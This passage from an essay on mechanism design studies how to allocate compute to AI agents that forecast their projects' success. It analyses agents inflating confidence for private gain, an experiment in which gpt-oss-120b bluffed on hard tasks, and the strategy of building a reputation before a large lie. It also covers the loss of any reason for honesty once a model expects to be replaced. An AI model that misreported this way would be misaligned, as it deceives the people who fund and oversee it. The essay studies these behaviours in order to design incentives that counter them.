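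After training, a payment works only if the agent cares about it. The agent might care about points because its prompt tells it to collect them, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. But if the agent wants funding only because of its instructions, whoever writes them could remove that motive. If it wants funding for some other reason, it may not care enough about points for a charge to offset the benefit of being funded.

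Charging agents future compute is more promising, because an agent that wants compute for its own purposes should mind losing some later. But the agent has to care about what happens after its current project, and an instance of a model that shuts down when the project ends might not care at all about next month's budget. Zhou and colleagues' proof covers agents that consider only the current round. The exchange rate is also uncertain, since a million tokens may be worth more to an agent now than later. Charging in compute can also hurt the allocator, because an agent with a belief of 0.50 fails half the time, and a run of bad luck may leave it without compute for a good project.

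### Agents with nothing to lose

A fee deters an agent only if the allocator can collect it. *Limited liability* means an agent can't lose more than it has been given. Suppose an agent has no points or compute of its own, and the allocator collects the fee of 0.34 at the end, out of the prize of 1. The agent keeps 0.66 if the project succeeds and has nothing to hand over if it fails. Either way, it has already received the private benefit of 0.04, so it gains by accepting whatever its belief, even 0.001.

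If the agent does have something to lose, the allocator can set the fee equal to that stake and adjust the prize. For a stake w, a fee of b + tR equals w when

R = (w − b)/t

The stake therefore has to be larger than the private benefit b for the contract to offer a prize. A stake only slightly larger than b allows only a small prize, which makes the contract very sensitive to mistakes about b. The table shows what happens in the running example if the allocator sets the contract for a benefit of 0.04 but the true benefit is 0.05.

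| Most the agent can lose | Prize | Lowest belief at which it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The allocator could give every applicant a stake of 0.34 and let it keep the stake if it declines the contract. An agent then compares 0.34 for declining with 0.04 + p for accepting, and again accepts only if p is at least 0.30. But this rewards agents for turning down their own projects. An agent with no real idea could submit an empty proposal, decline the contract and keep the 0.34. Software can submit such proposals in large numbers, so the allocator would have to limit how many stakes it gives out.

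Chen and colleagues solve this by having each provider deposit a reserve before taking part, from which the buyer can collect any losses. This suits companies with money. An AI agent could build up a reserve from earlier prizes, but a new agent with a good project and no balance still couldn't pay the fee.

Training reward avoids the problem. A developer can give a reward of −0.30 to an agent that owns nothing, because the penalty works by making the behavior less likely.

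## Refused projects and the outcomes nobody sees

An allocator can't compute a Brier score for a project it refused, because nobody finds out whether the project would have succeeded. The earlier calculations assumed it could score refused projects too. Without that assumption, even an agent that gets no private benefit from funding has a reason to misreport.

Suppose the allocator funds every project with a report of at least 0.30, pays funded agents their Brier scores and pays the others nothing. An agent that gives its project a 0.15 chance of success gets 0 if it reports honestly. If it reports 0.30, it gets funded and expects a score of 0.85. A fixed payment to refused agents doesn't solve the problem. An agent that is certain to fail could report 0.30 and collect 0.91, so the payment would have to be at least 0.91 to keep that agent honest. But an agent that believes its chance is 0.50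 expects only 0.75 from an honest report, so it would do better to report 0.29 and take the payment for refusal, as would every agent with a belief between 0.30 and 0.90.

### Two developers and one job

Researchers first studied this problem in *decision markets*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Experts forecast what would happen under each option, and each new forecast replaces the last. An expert earns the score of their forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. The decision maker then picks the option with the best final forecast and cancels payments for forecasts about the other options.

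*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert who doesn't care which developer gets the job believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert reports these figures, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because the forecast for B hasn't changed. If the expert instead reports 70% for A and 65% for B, the manager hires A, the worse developer. The expert then earns an expected 0.01 under the Brier score for correcting A's forecast, and the lie about B is never scored because the manager cancels that market.

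The incentive can be stronger when a bad option looks good. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives a second example, in which a company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. The expert can earn money for this knowledge only if the company invests in solar, so it does best to claim that wind has no chance. An agent that knows a popular research project is weak would be in the same position.

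Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can prevent this in a decision market where the decision maker always picks the best-looking option. Even with a single expert, no score can make honesty strictly best for every forecast, because forecasts about rejected options never affect the payment. They also showed that a single expert may mislead the decision maker about which option is best if the score is *symmetric*, meaning it treats success and failure alike, as the Brier and logarithmic scores do.

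In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) recounts an example in which one option has a 50% chance of success and the other has 25%. Under the logarithmic score, an expert who reports honestly gets the first option chosen and expects a score of −0.69. If the expert claims that the first option has only a 20% chance, the decision maker picks the second, and the expert expects −0.56 because the second option, though worse, is easier to predict. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) still treats these results as a known limit and lists ways around it, including random choice.

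### Funding some projects at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues fix this by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing the score for the chosen option by that chance. They compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions the assistant is unlikely to grade, unless those questions count for more when the assistant does grade them.

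Suppose the manager hires the developer with the better final forecast nine times in ten, and the other one time in ten. The expert raises A's forecast from 0.60 to 0.70. Before any scaling, this change earns 0.07 if A finishes on time and −0.13 if A is late. Since A has only a one in ten chance of getting the job, the manager multiplies these amounts by ten. The expert's expected payment is

0.1 × (0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 1.30) = 0.01

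This is what the expert would expect without scaling if the manager were certain to hire A. If the expert lies about B to get A hired, A's chance of getting the job rises to nine in ten, but the payments for A shrink to about 0.078 and −0.144, so their expected value is still 0.01. Because the manager might still hire B, the false forecast of 0.65 also lowers the expert's expected payment by 0.15², or 0.0225. Lying therefore reduces the expert's expected total from 0.01 to −0.0125.

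The expected payment stays the same however small A's chance of getting the job is, but the payments themselves grow.

| Chance that the manager hires A | Payment if A is hired and on time | Payment if A is hired and late | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | −0.26 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.70 | −1.30 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 7 | −13 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 70 | −130 | 0.01 |

Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty strictly best only if every option always has some chance of being chosen. They also show that payments must grow in this way as that chance approaches zero, so the decision maker's possible losses have no upper limit. A fixed budget therefore sets a minimum chance for each option, equal to the largest unscaled payment divided by the budget. If the manager can pay at most 0.5, A must have at least a 14% chance of getting the job, and the manager can give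 the remaining probability to the favorite.

The decision maker can set each option's chance of being chosen after reading the final forecasts, as long as the experts believe that every option will have some chance and that the payments will be scaled to match. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) presents a version in which experts trade securities instead of submitting forecasts, with the same expected payments.

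### What the lottery costs

An allocator that considers projects one at a time can fund all the good ones with certainty. It needs a lottery only for the projects it would otherwise refuse. In the running example, a success is worth 100 and the compute costs 30. If beliefs are spread evenly, the average belief for refused projects is 0.15, so funding one at random loses 15 on average. The table gives the loss averaged over all proposals, for the same two spreads of beliefs as before.

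| Chance of funding a refused project | Multiplier for its score | Loss with beliefs from 0 to 1 | Loss with beliefs from 0 to 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.45 | 1.13 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

With perfect information, the allocator would gain 24.5 per proposal in the first case, and even a 10% lottery would give up little of that. The lottery does the most damage when good projects are rare, as in the second case. There the allocator would gain only about 1.3 per proposal, and a 10% lottery uses up nine tenths of that.

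The allocator can reduce the loss by giving worse projects a smaller chance. Giving a 20% chance to a project reported at 0.25 loses 1 on average, and giving a 1% chance to one reported at 0.05 loses 0.25. But smaller chances require larger payments. At a 5% chance, the allocator multiplies the Brier score by 20, so it may owe almost 20 to an agent whose project wins the lottery and fails as predicted. The allocator could instead give every agent 1 and impose a scaled penalty for inaccuracy, but if a project reported at 0.15 succeeded, the penalty would be 14, which an agent with few assets couldn't pay. Large, rare payments also distort the reports of risk-averse agents, as with the sparse audits in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

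If the payment is a training reward, nobody has to fund it, but with a 1% lottery only one refused project in a hundred produces an outcome to train on. Hudson points out that very small chances therefore require very large amounts of training data.

The allocator also has to keep its promise to fund projects that it expects to fail. Chen, Kash and colleagues concede that a manager can't make this promise credibly, because a manager will always prefer to hire the faster developer. An automated allocator might be more believable if it used a public source of random numbers and its operators couldn't overrule the draw.

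The lottery supplies the missing outcomes but barely reduces the incentive to lie for a private benefit. If refused projects have a 5% chance of being funded, a report of 0.30 raises an agent's chance of funding by 95 percentage points, which is worth 0.038 to an agent that gets a private benefit of 0.04 from funding. Agents within about 0.195 of the threshold will then lie, compared with 0.20 when the allocator could see every outcome.

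The allocator can deal with both problems by dividing the Brier score by the chance of funding and deducting the private benefit of 0.04 from the payment to every agent it funds, including lottery winners. The deduction comes from Boutilier's model, which assumes that experts care about the decision but that it doesn't affect the event they forecast. The division comes from a model by Chen, Kash and colleagues, which assumes that the decision affects the outcome but that experts don't care which decision is made.

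### Scoring agents against each other

Hudson avoids the lottery by using two or more agents. Each agent forecasts every option and receives its own score minus the average score of the others. The allocator always picks the option with the highest forecast from any agent. An agent that steers the allocator toward a more predictable option gains nothing, because the change raises its rivals' scores as much as its own. If a rival understates the best option, an honest agent can get that option chosen and then outscore the rival.

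Hudson proves that the allocator picks the best option in every equilibrium of this game, and that among symmetric scores, only *zero-sum* ones, where one agent's gain is always the others' loss, can achieve this. In a simulation with eight possible actions, models that Hudson trained on an ordinary score learned to steer the decision. They became very accurate about the chosen action and less accurate about the rest, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Training on the zero-sum score prevented this and reduced steering in models that had already learned it.

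The proofs assume that all the agents know the true probabilities. This assumption fits research proposals poorly, because an agent that has already run a first test may know something its rivals don't. Rivals can't profit by correcting an overstated forecast if they don't recognize that it is overstated.

Another way to avoid random choice is to use *proxy outcomes*, which *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explores. An allocator could, for example, run a small pilot of every project and score the agents' forecasts of the pilot results. Every proposal would then have an outcome, but accurate forecasts of the pilots would be useful only if the pilot results were informative about the full projects.

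### Shares in the outcome

An allocator can also reward the agent for the value of what it recommends rather than for its accuracy. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert that recommends one option and forecasts its result, and a decision maker that always follows the recommendation. The simplest payment that works is a fixed share of the value produced. An expert with a 1% share earns the most by recommending the option with the highest expected value. The decision maker doesn't need to know what the other options would have produced.

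Selling the expert shares at rising prices gives it a reason to state its confidence accurately, which a fixed share does not. Each share pays 1 if the recommended project succeeds. The price starts near zero and rises steadily as the expert buys more. The expert stops buying when the price reaches the probability it assigns to success, so the final price reveals that probability.

Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, give a score that works in the same way, which extends one by Othman and Sandholm. For a report r, with y equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expert receives

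2ry − r²

This is equivalent to buying 2r shares for a total price of r². An honest expert with belief p expects to earn p², so it prefers projects that are more likely to succeed. Suppose two projects have chances of success of 0.80 and 0.70. If the expert recommends the first and reports honestly, it expects to earn 0.64. If it recommends the second, it expects to earn 0.49 with an honest report and 0.48 if it reports 0.80.

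If the allocator might refuse every project, it can open the sale at the funding threshold. With an opening price of 0.30, an agent that believes 0.15 does best to buy nothing. If it claimed 0.50, it would spend 0.16 on 0.4 shares that it expects to pay only 0.06. An agent that believes 0.50 would expect the same shares to pay 0.20.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a payment never rewards a bad recommendation, the expected value of the recommended option is the only fact about its result that the payment can strictly reward the expert for reporting. If a project can only succeed or fail, and the value of success is known, the expected value is enough to work out the probability of success. In other cases, it leaves out a lot. For example, a project certain to return 30 has the same expected value as one with a 1% chance of returning 3,000. If the expert could earn more by correctly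 describing the safe project than by correctly describing the risky one, it would recommend the safe project even when that project was worth slightly less.

An ordinary accuracy score has this defect. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the best option could lead to any of several equally likely outcomes, while another option is certain to lead to a bad one. With ten possible outcomes for the best option, an honest forecast scores 0.1 for that option and 1 for the bad one under their version of the Brier score. The expert therefore recommends the bad option and accurately predicts the bad result.

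Shares require the allocator to put a value on each outcome. Hudson considers this a serious drawback, because people often find it hard to specify what they want. A research allocator would have to decide what a proof or a new training method is worth before it could pay out on a share.

### Why experts must not profit from failure

In ordinary markets, traders who think a price is too high can *sell short*, or take a position that pays off when the price falls. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that an allocator has to forbid this, because an expert with a short position in the allocator's returns could earn money by recommending a project that it expected to fail. Similarly, a reviewer that earns a bonus whenever a funded project fails might approve weak projects to collect the bonus.

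This rule makes it hard to reward experts for how much they contribute. An expert that holds shares in a good project expects a profit even if its information turns out to be useless, whereas in a prediction market an expert that merely agrees with the current forecast expects to earn nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest giving out shares according to how useful an expert's information is expected to be, judged before anyone sees it. An expert whose information has no expected value would then get no shares.

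The share must also be large enough to cover the cost of the agent's work. Suppose a test would raise the allocator's expected return by 20 and cost the agent 8 to run. An agent with a 30% share would receive only 6 of the increase, so it wouldn't run the test. With a 50% share, it would receive 10 and run the test, leaving the allocator the other 10. If the allocator could order the test and reimburse the cost, it would keep 12.

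In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (2020), Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which payment is safest when the allocator doesn't know what information is available or what it costs. A single expert should get half the return. The allocator's shortfall from the ideal is then at most half the value of the best information, and no other payment guarantees a smaller shortfall. With n experts, each should get 1/(n + 1) of the return. These shares are very large, and an allocator that knows information is cheap can offer much less.

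### Shares when funding has a private benefit

The expert in these models cares only about its payment, but an agent with a private benefit gains from funding even if its shares lose money. In the sale that opened at a price of 0.30, an agent whose belief is 0.15 could claim exactly 0.30, buy no shares and get the compute without paying. The allocator therefore has to require a minimum purchase. If each funded agent must buy R shares at 0.30 each, the sale becomes the fee-and-prize contract with a prize of R, but without the part of the fee that covers the private benefit b. The agent then wants the compute whenever its belief is above 0.30 − b/R. If b is 0.04, the cutoff is 0.26 with one share and 0.296 with ten. When the allocator doesn't know b, shares therefore protect it much better than a Brier score does, and they don't require a lottery.

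The agent must be able to bear losses. If the project fails, it loses 0.30 with one share and 3 with ten. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that proportional shares don't work under limited liability if the return can be negative, unless the decision maker can always guarantee a return of zero. An allocator can't do that once it has used the compute.

Competition for the same compute creates another problem. An agent that holds shares only in its own project has no reason to make way for a better one, so the allocator might instead give it shares in the total return. Suppose there is compute for one project, each agent has one share that is worth 1 if the chosen project succeeds, and the private benefit of winning is again 0.04. An agent that believes its own project has a 0.40 chance of success would lose 0.10 on its share by displacing a project with a 0.50 chance, so it doesn't want to win.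 But an agent that believes its project has a 0.47 chance would lose only 0.03 and gain 0.04, so it still wants to displace the better project.

An agent facing an honest rival does best by adding 0.04 to its report. If the rival also adds 0.04, the agent has to add 0.08, and the reports can keep climbing until they are useless. Charging the winner 0.04 removes the reason to start inflating reports, but the allocator again has to know the private benefit.

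Larger shares don't help if the agent can influence the judgment of whether its project succeeded. Della Penna proves that higher stakes can outweigh an adviser's interest in a decision if that interest is limited, but can't make up for the adviser's influence over its own evaluation. Suppose an agent's persuasive write-up raises its chance of a favorable verdict by 0.10. The agent then wants funding whenever its belief is above 0.20 − b/R. Selling it more shares shrinks b/R, but the cutoff never rises above 0.20 because each additional share also pays out on a false success.

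## Weighting an agent's reports by its track record

An allocator that deals with the same agent many times can compare the agent's past reports with what happened. An agent that overstates a project's chances may then get less compute later, even if the allocator can't penalize it today.

The simplest use of a record is to correct new reports by past error, as *Agora* does. Suppose an agent has reported about 0.80 for 20 projects, and 8 of them succeeded. Twenty projects are too few to rely on the observed rate of 0.40 alone, so the allocator might treat the agent's own number as if it were worth ten earlier projects. It then reads the next 0.80 as

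(8 + 10 × 0.80)/(20 + 10) = 0.53

After 100 projects reported at 0.80, of which 40 succeeded, the correction would lower a report of 0.80 to 0.44. If the agent strategically switches to reporting 0.95, the correction will lag until enough of the projects reported at 0.95 have failed.

If several agents forecast the same project, the allocator can give more influence to those with better records. An agent's share of this influence is its *track-record weight*. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, update the weights after each outcome as follows:

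new weight = w[1 − ε(ℓ − L)]

Here w is the agent's old weight and ℓ is its squared error, (r − y)². L is the weighted average of all the agents' squared errors, and ε, which is at most 0.5, controls how fast the weights change. An agent gains weight when its squared error is below L, and the weights always add up to 1.

The table shows a run with ε at 0.5. Agent A is well informed, B overstates every project's chances, and C always reports 0.50.

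| Project | Reports of A, B and C | Outcome | Weights of A, B and C afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.50 | Failure | 0.370, 0.295, 0.335 |
| 2 | 0.30, 0.80, 0.50 | Failure | 0.410, 0.246, 0.344 |
| 3 | 0.70, 0.90, 0.50 | Success | 0.417, 0.260, 0.323 |

B regains some weight in the third round because its high report happened to be right. If the agents then report 0.20, 0.60 and 0.50 for a fourth project, the weighted average is 0.40, compared with 0.43 with equal weights, so three outcomes make little difference.

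An agent can also stake the weight its earlier forecasts earned. In a *wagering mechanism*, as Neyman describes it, experts put up stakes and the mechanism redistributes them according to how well each expert forecast. Freeman and colleagues derived their update from one such mechanism, so each agent in effect bets a fraction ε of its weight on every forecast.

The allocator could also award points and let agents spend them on the fee-and-prize contract described earlier, which has a fee of 0.34 and a prize of 1. An agent that keeps entering projects with a 0.10 chance of success loses an average of 0.24 points per project, so a balance of 2 lasts for about eight projects. An agent whose projects have a 0.50 chance gains an average of 0.16 points per project. An agent's balance limits how much compute it can win with false reports before it must earn more points.

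### Agents that want influence

An agent may value weight for its own sake, because weight brings influence over later decisions. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, asked which updates keep such an agent honest. They considered rules that multiply an agent's weight by a factor f(r, y), which depends on its report and the outcome. An agent with belief p expects its new weight to be

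w[p f(r, 1) + (1 − p) f(r, 0)]

The old weight w only scales this expression, so the agent chooses r to maximize the part in brackets, which is its expected score under f. Honesty is therefore always a best choice exactly when f is a proper scoring rule. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that this also holds for a group of agents who want to maximize their combined weight.

The update 1 − ε(r − y)² passes this test because it is a rescaled Brier score. Replacing the squared error with the absolute error, |r − y|, would reward the agent in proportion to the probability it gave to whatever happened. As in the earlier weather example, this encourages exaggeration. An agent does best to report 1 if its belief is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below. This mistake is easy to make. When Roughgarden and Schrijvers wrote, the election site FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute error.

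Roughgarden and Schrijvers treat an agent's weight as independent of the other agents. Freeman and colleagues argue that influence is relative, since doubling everyone's weight changes no one's influence. Standard methods multiply each weight by its factor and then divide by the total. Because of this division, an agent can sometimes expect a larger share of the weight by lying, even when the factor is a proper score. In their example, one agent believes a project has a 0.50 chance of success, and all the others report 0. If the project succeeds, the others lose a lot of weight, so each unit the first agent keeps is a larger share of the total. The first agent therefore benefits more from a good score when the project succeeds than when it fails. With three agents and ε at 0.5, its best report is about 0.53.

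The update in the table above avoids this problem because subtracting L keeps the total at 1 without division. An agent's expected new weight then changes in proportion to its expected Brier score.

Freeman and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an allocator using this update can fall behind the best single agent. With K agents and T forecasts, its total squared error exceeds the best agent's by at most 2√(T ln K), if it chooses ε to suit K and T. For ten agents, this limit is 0.03 per forecast after 10,000 forecasts but 0.30 after 100. An allocator that always forecast 0.50 would have a squared error of only 0.25 per forecast, so the guarantee is of little use for a small portfolio of research projects.

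The method may perform much better in practice than its guarantee. Freeman and colleagues tested it on public forecasts of the 267 games in a season of American football, and it did almost as well as a standard method that doesn't guarantee honest reports. Both methods used the same recorded forecasts, so the test doesn't show how much strategic reports would have hurt the standard one.

The honesty result covers agents that care only about their weight immediately after the current forecast. An agent that looks further ahead can sometimes gain by misreporting, although the gains in Freeman and colleagues' examples were negligible. Reports may also be nearly honest over long runs under standard methods. For one of these methods, *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) recounts a proof that the largest sensible misreport shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number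 of forecasts, so it is ten times smaller with 10,000 forecasts than with 100.

None of these models includes a private benefit to the agent from funding. In the table's first round, an agent that raised its report from 0.15 to 0.30 would expect to lose only 0.0025 of the total weight. If the higher report also won it a budget, the agent would probably accept that loss.

### When only the best forecaster wins

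Many forecasting competitions add up proper scores and give a prize to whoever has the highest total. An allocator does something similar if it gives next month's compute to the agent with the best record. This removes the incentive for honesty, because agents now care about their rank instead of their expected score.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has a 0.80 chance of happening and one who believes it has a 0.90 chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 0.20 chance of winning. If she reports 0.91 instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which raises her estimated chance of winning to 0.80. The winner of a 2017 competition to forecast college basketball games used this kind of reasoning. He modeled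 what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Forecasting more events doesn't always encourage honest reports. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best forecaster may have a reason to understate her confidence. In the paper's example, she knows the true probabilities, while her rivals know nothing and report 0.50 for everything. She is so far ahead that she can lose only through bad luck, and more moderate reports make her score less variable. With at least 32 events whose true chance is 0.90, she does better to report 0.70 than anything close to 0.90. Weak forecasters have a reason to overstate their confidence, since a wild guess may be their only chance of winning. Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants will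 be roughly honest if each thinks it could win and is unsure enough about the other's reports.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition can make honesty strictly best if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. Their repair is to draw the winner by lottery. With n agents, each agent's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n)(own score − average score of the others)

An agent's chance rises in proportion to its own proper score, so it maximizes that chance by reporting honestly. In the example above, the first forecaster estimates that an honest report of 0.80 gives her a 50.5% chance and a report of 0.91 gives her a 49.9% chance.

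But this lottery favors the best agent only weakly. No agent's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, twice what a random draw would give, so the best of ten agents wins at most one time in five. For many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues instead run a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning then approaches certainty as the number of events grows, but this can take many events. If two agents' average Brier scores differ by 0.05, which is about what an agent loses by inflating every report by 0.22, picking the better agent with 95% confidence would take about 1,100 projects.

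Those projects must also be independent. If ten projects all depend on the same idea and fail together, the allocator learns little more about the forecasters than it would from one project.

### What a good record can leave out

A record can be calibrated and still be little help in choosing between projects, as with the corrected reports in Kaddour and colleagues' study. In 1998, the economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved the much stronger result that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events. This holds even if an opponent who knows the forecaster's method picks each outcome to make its forecasts look bad, as long as the opponent can't predict the forecaster's random choices.

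A simple version of the method needs only a tally of past forecasts and their outcomes. The forecaster looks for two neighboring forecasts, such as 0.30 and 0.31, where events have happened too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. It then picks between them at random. Whatever happens next, the new error tends to offset an old one. Such a pair always exists unless some forecast is already accurate, because events can't happen less than 0% or more than 100% of the time.

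Good calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of knowledge. A proper score is better evidence because it also rewards reports that distinguish successes from failures, but the average score depends on how hard the questions were. The earlier agent that reported 0.77 for projects that succeeded 22% of the time averaged a Brier score of 0.526. If it adds nine trivial forecasts for every research forecast, reporting 0.99 for things that happen 99% of the time, its average rises to 0.944, well above the 0.828 of an honest agent that forecasts only research projects. Comparing agents on the same questions removes this advantage. Under Freeman and colleagues' update, for example, an easy forecast earns no weight if the other agents find it just as easy.

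Track records can also make honest agents look dishonest. Suppose the true chances of success for a group of projects vary around 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each agent honestly reports an estimate that is right on average but has random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of ten such estimates will average about 0.37, while that project's true chance will average about 0.23. If success is worth 100 and the funding threshold is 0.30, the allocator spends 30 for an expected return of 23. With 100 agents, the highest estimate averages about 0.48 and the true chance about 0.26.

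James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. The allocator picks the project partly for its merits and partly because its agent greatly overestimated it. To correct for this, the allocator should move every estimate toward the average before comparing them. Here it should keep only a fifth of each estimate's distance from 0.20, so it should treat 0.37 as about 0.23. Past forecasts can show how large the errors usually are. An allocator that doesn't adjust the estimates will find that funded projects disappoint, and may wrongly conclude that their agents lied.

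### A model with a reputation to protect

Reputation might discourage lying even if the allocator never scores a forecast. *The Confidence Game*, by Raghu Arghal, Saswati Sarkar and Shirin Saeedi Bidokhti, studies this in a two-round model. In each round, a user has a task worth 1. She can do it herself at a cost of 0.50 and be certain to succeed, or pay an agent 0.10 to try it. The agent has a 0.85 chance of success on an easy task and a 0.15 chance on a hard one. It knows which kind of task it has, and reports either high or low confidence. The user should therefore delegate only if the agent's chance of success is above 0.60.

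The agent receives its fee whether or not it succeeds. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest and always reports the truth, or strategic and maximizes its fees. She also doesn't know its ability. High-ability agents get easy tasks 80% of the time, and low-ability agents 20% of the time. She learns about the agent's honesty and ability from its reports and from the outcomes of the tasks she delegates.

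Strategic agents won't stay honest in this model. If the user expected them to be honest, she would take a high report as proof of an easy task and attribute any failure to bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task could then report high confidence, collect the fee and fail without damaging its reputation.

How often the agent bluffs depends on its reputation. If the user trusts it enough to forgive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would lose it the second fee, bluffing earns the first fee but has a 0.85 chance of losing the second. The agent then bluffs every time only if it values the first fee at more than 0.85 times the second. Otherwise it bluffs some of the time, because a user who never expected bluffs would forgive failures, which would make bluffing safe again. A good record therefore doesn't guarantee honest reports, because it also makes the user more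 likely to forgive a failed bluff.

The researchers had the language model gpt-oss-120b play the agent. The prompt stated the true chance of success, so inflated reports couldn't be honest mistakes. Across 100 combinations of reputation and payoff weights, the model reported high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones. Where the theory predicts that it should always bluff, it bluffed 72% of the time. The model seems to have been too cautious. When the user was certain to accept a high report, the payoffs the model stated implied only a 68% chance that the user would accept.

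The prompt told the model that it was a strategic agent and should maximize its payoff, so the result doesn't show whether the model would have this motive without being told to. The bluffing rate also depended on the prompt's wording, ranging from 62% to 86% of hard tasks under four other versions.

In a second experiment, the model had to judge its chances of correctly answering real multiple-choice mathematics questions. The researchers asked each question once without the game and once inside it.

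| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Confidence minus share correct | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Difference in confidence between right and wrong answers | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share correct when confidence was at least 0.90 | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled in the game, partly because inflated reports raised average confidence by 0.035, but more because accuracy fell by 0.061. The researchers couldn't identify why the game made the answers worse. More than half the reports in the game were exactly 1.0, and confidence became much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. This is clearer evidence of a change in reporting than the wider gap is.

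The researchers then calculated that, given the behavior in the first experiment, a user who believed every report would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Being more suspicious would recover less than a third of this loss. The remaining 71% arises because the reports no longer distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, and even a user who knows exactly how often the agent bluffs can't recover that information. If every agent were strategic, the trusting user would do better without agents unless more than 64% of them had high ability.

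The researchers calculated these losses from the model's reports and did not measure how real users would respond. About two thirds of the loss falls in the second round, where they assumed that strategic agents always bluff. A longer relationship would have more rounds in which reputation still matters, so the loss might be smaller.

### Saving credibility for a large lie

An agent's best plan may be to tell the truth for a long time and then lie when it matters most. In a model the economist Joel Sobel published in 1985, a decision maker doesn't know whether an adviser is a friend or an enemy. The enemy gives accurate advice on small matters to build trust, then lies when enough is at stake. The decision maker benefits from the accurate advice, but the track record it creates makes the final lie more effective.

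Suppose an agent expects to win five more budgets honestly, each with a private benefit of 0.04, for a total of 0.20. Its current project has a 0.10 chance of success, but it could get the project funded by reporting 0.95. If the project then failed, the allocator would never fund the agent again. Lying gains the agent 0.04 but has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18, so the agent should tell the truth. If only one more budget remained, the expected loss would be 0.036, and lying would be better. Lying would also be better with all five budgets remaining if the current project were ten times as valuable to the agent, because the gain would then be 0.40.

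This suggests that an allocator should limit an agent's budget in proportion to what the agent has already shown it can handle, and shouldn't decide on a very large project from a record of small ones alone. The allocator can also hold back some of the agent's earnings until its last project is finished. A stake in points helps too, because both measures leave the agent with something to lose at the end.

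The punishment in this example makes sense only if a failure is strong evidence of a lie. That is reasonable after a report of 0.95, but not after a report of 0.01, because an honest agent nearly always fails when it reports so low a chance of success. It takes a great many such reports for the record to provide much evidence of whether the agent is honest.

### Copies and successors

An allocator that weights an AI agent's reports by its track record has to decide which results belong to that record. A human forecaster has one record, but an operator can run many copies of an agent, change their instructions, or replace the model.

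If each copy has its own record, an operator can easily produce copies with good records. Suppose the operator starts 100 copies, and each reports either 0 or 1 at random for five projects that each have an even chance of success. About three copies will get all five right, and the operator can keep those and delete the rest. New copies also shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt, because an agent with a bad record could then escape it by starting again as a new copy.

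Pooling the copies' results prevents this and gives the allocator more data, but it weakens each copy's incentive to report honestly. If the allocator averages the results of ten copies, one copy's failure lowers the shared record only a tenth as much as it would lower that copy's own record. In the example above, the loss from the lie would fall from 0.18 to about 0.018, less than the gain of 0.04. Copies of one model are also likely to reason alike, so if one lies, the others may too.

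An agent's track record predicts the accuracy of its future reports only if the agent keeps behaving the same way. A new model may be more or less overconfident than its predecessor of the same name, as with the Claude models in Barkan and colleagues' coding tests. When a new model replaces an old one, an allocator could give it a small part of the old record's weight and let new results replace that quickly.

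If the old model can predict that it will be replaced and its record discarded, it is in its last round, and the record no longer gives it an incentive to report honestly. Letting the successor inherit the record might restore that incentive, but only if the old model's goals include the successor doing well.

### Good incentives without penalties

Limited liability makes many of the best contracts impossible to enforce. Suppose an allocator offers an agent 10% of each project's net return. If a success is worth 100 and the compute is worth 30, the agent gains 7 from a success and owes 3 after a failure. If it cares only about this payment, it will accept projects with a chance of success above 0.30, which is what the allocator wants. But if the agent has no money and the allocator can't collect the 3, it will accept any project.

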